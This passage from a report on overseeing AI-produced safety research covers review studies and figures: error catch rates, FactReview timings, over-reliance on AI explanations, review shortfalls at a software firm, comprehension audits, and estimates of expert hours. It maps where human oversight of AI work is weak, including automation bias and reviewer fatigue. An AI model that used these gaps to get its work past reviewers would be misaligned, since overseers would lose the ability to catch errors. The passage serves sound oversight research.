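People can examine a few studies much more carefully than a thousand. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose *compactification*, in which an AI produces a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Another AI reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original ones. The accuracy of its predictions measures how well the new studies capture the original research.

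This would save expert time and leave fewer dependencies to trace. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, even when that research is wrong. If one study could replace all ten in the earlier example, it would get a perfect score and the risk would still be 1.1%. Still, a person with only one study to read is more likely to notice and question the assumption.

Asking an AI to select the most important studies would be simpler, but the reviewers would then have to trust its choice, and it might leave out the one study that contradicts the rest.

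### How much reviewers catch, with and without AI

Human review is a weaker check than many people assume. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. The best AI reviewers have since caught much larger shares of inserted errors, though in different papers.

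AI can make human reviewers faster and more thorough. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students review 36 papers. Each paper got one review without AI, one with a report from OpenAI's Codex, and one with a report from FactReview, a system that checks a paper's claims against other literature and the paper's own code.

| Help | Minutes per paper | Known issues found |
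|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 5.6 |
| Codex | 33.7 | 7.1 |
| FactReview | 24.8 | 9.4 |

The times include reading the AI report but not producing it. The annotators built the list of known issues partly from claims that FactReview's own software extracted, which may have favoured FactReview.

In one condition of their study, Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with an explanation of each. Accuracy on the questions the model was unsure about rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI's suggestions were correct, but only 5.3 points when they were wrong, which could be chance. People mostly got better at accepting correct answers, but a safety reviewer's main job is to reject wrong ones.

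In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an AI's explanation trusted and relied on the AI more, and were worse at detecting its errors. A tool that provided supporting information without recommending a decision lowered their reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Checkers should therefore write down their own judgement before reading the AI's, and rejecting a claim should take no more work than accepting it.

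Even with AI help, a couple of hours may not be enough to find hidden errors. In a 2026 test, AI-assisted auditors who had about two hours per machine-learning study distinguished altered studies from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.68. This means a random altered study got a higher suspicion score than a random honest one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Human and AI reviewers notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of published papers. AI reviewers raised 26% of the issues without any human reviewer mentioning them. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of issues and pairs of humans on 3%, so a second person adds more variety than a second AI. The ratings took 469 hours, or just under ten minutes per criticism. This report assumes that settling a disputed claim takes half an hour, about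 three times as long, but it may require a new experiment.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies already have more AI-produced work than their staff can read closely. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the proposed code changes. The number of changes had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

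| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company let more of the work bypass human reviewers, who did not become twice as fast. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A flawed safety analysis might not cause a visible failure until long after a release, so the developer would have even less warning.

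Reviewers also find it hard to stay attentive when almost every analysis they check is sound. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists this as an open problem for people who audit AI systems. Planting flaws in some of the analyses could keep reviewers alert.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes checking whether the people responsible for AI-produced work understand it. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question its human owners for up to 90 minutes. The owners may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. If they cannot explain an important part, any release that depends on the work has to wait.

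If a team fails to understand 25% of the work it produces, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Passing an audit would show that somebody understands the work well enough to notice if new evidence contradicts it, but the work could still be wrong, since people can understand an argument and share its mistake.

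### Expert hours for the overall judgement

Most of the figures for the sample report are guesses, because the closest task with measured times is reviewing scientific papers. Students in the FactReview study took 95.6 minutes per paper without AI. If each of the report's five parts takes as long as a paper, one person would need about eight hours to read them all critically.

| Step | Expert hours | Basis |
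|---|---|---|
| Two experts read the report and the results of the checks separately | 16 | Measured time per paper; five papers' worth is a guess |
| Judge whether the tests measure what matters | 8 | Guess |
| Look for missing tests and evidence | 6 | Guess |
| Trace shared assumptions and combine the evidence | 8 | Guess |
| Write two separate risk estimates and discuss the differences | 6 | Guess |
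| The two experts question two of the developer's staff | 6 | Proposed limit of 90 minutes; four people is a guess |
| Total | 50 | |

At $150 an hour, these 50 hours cost $7,500, almost four times what the analyst spent on the report and an eighth of the cost of redoing it. If the four steps marked as guesses took half as long, the total would be 36 hours, or $5,400; if they took twice as long, 78 hours, or $11,700. AI help like FactReview's might cut the reading from 16 hours to 4, saving $1,800, but the experts would then be more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.
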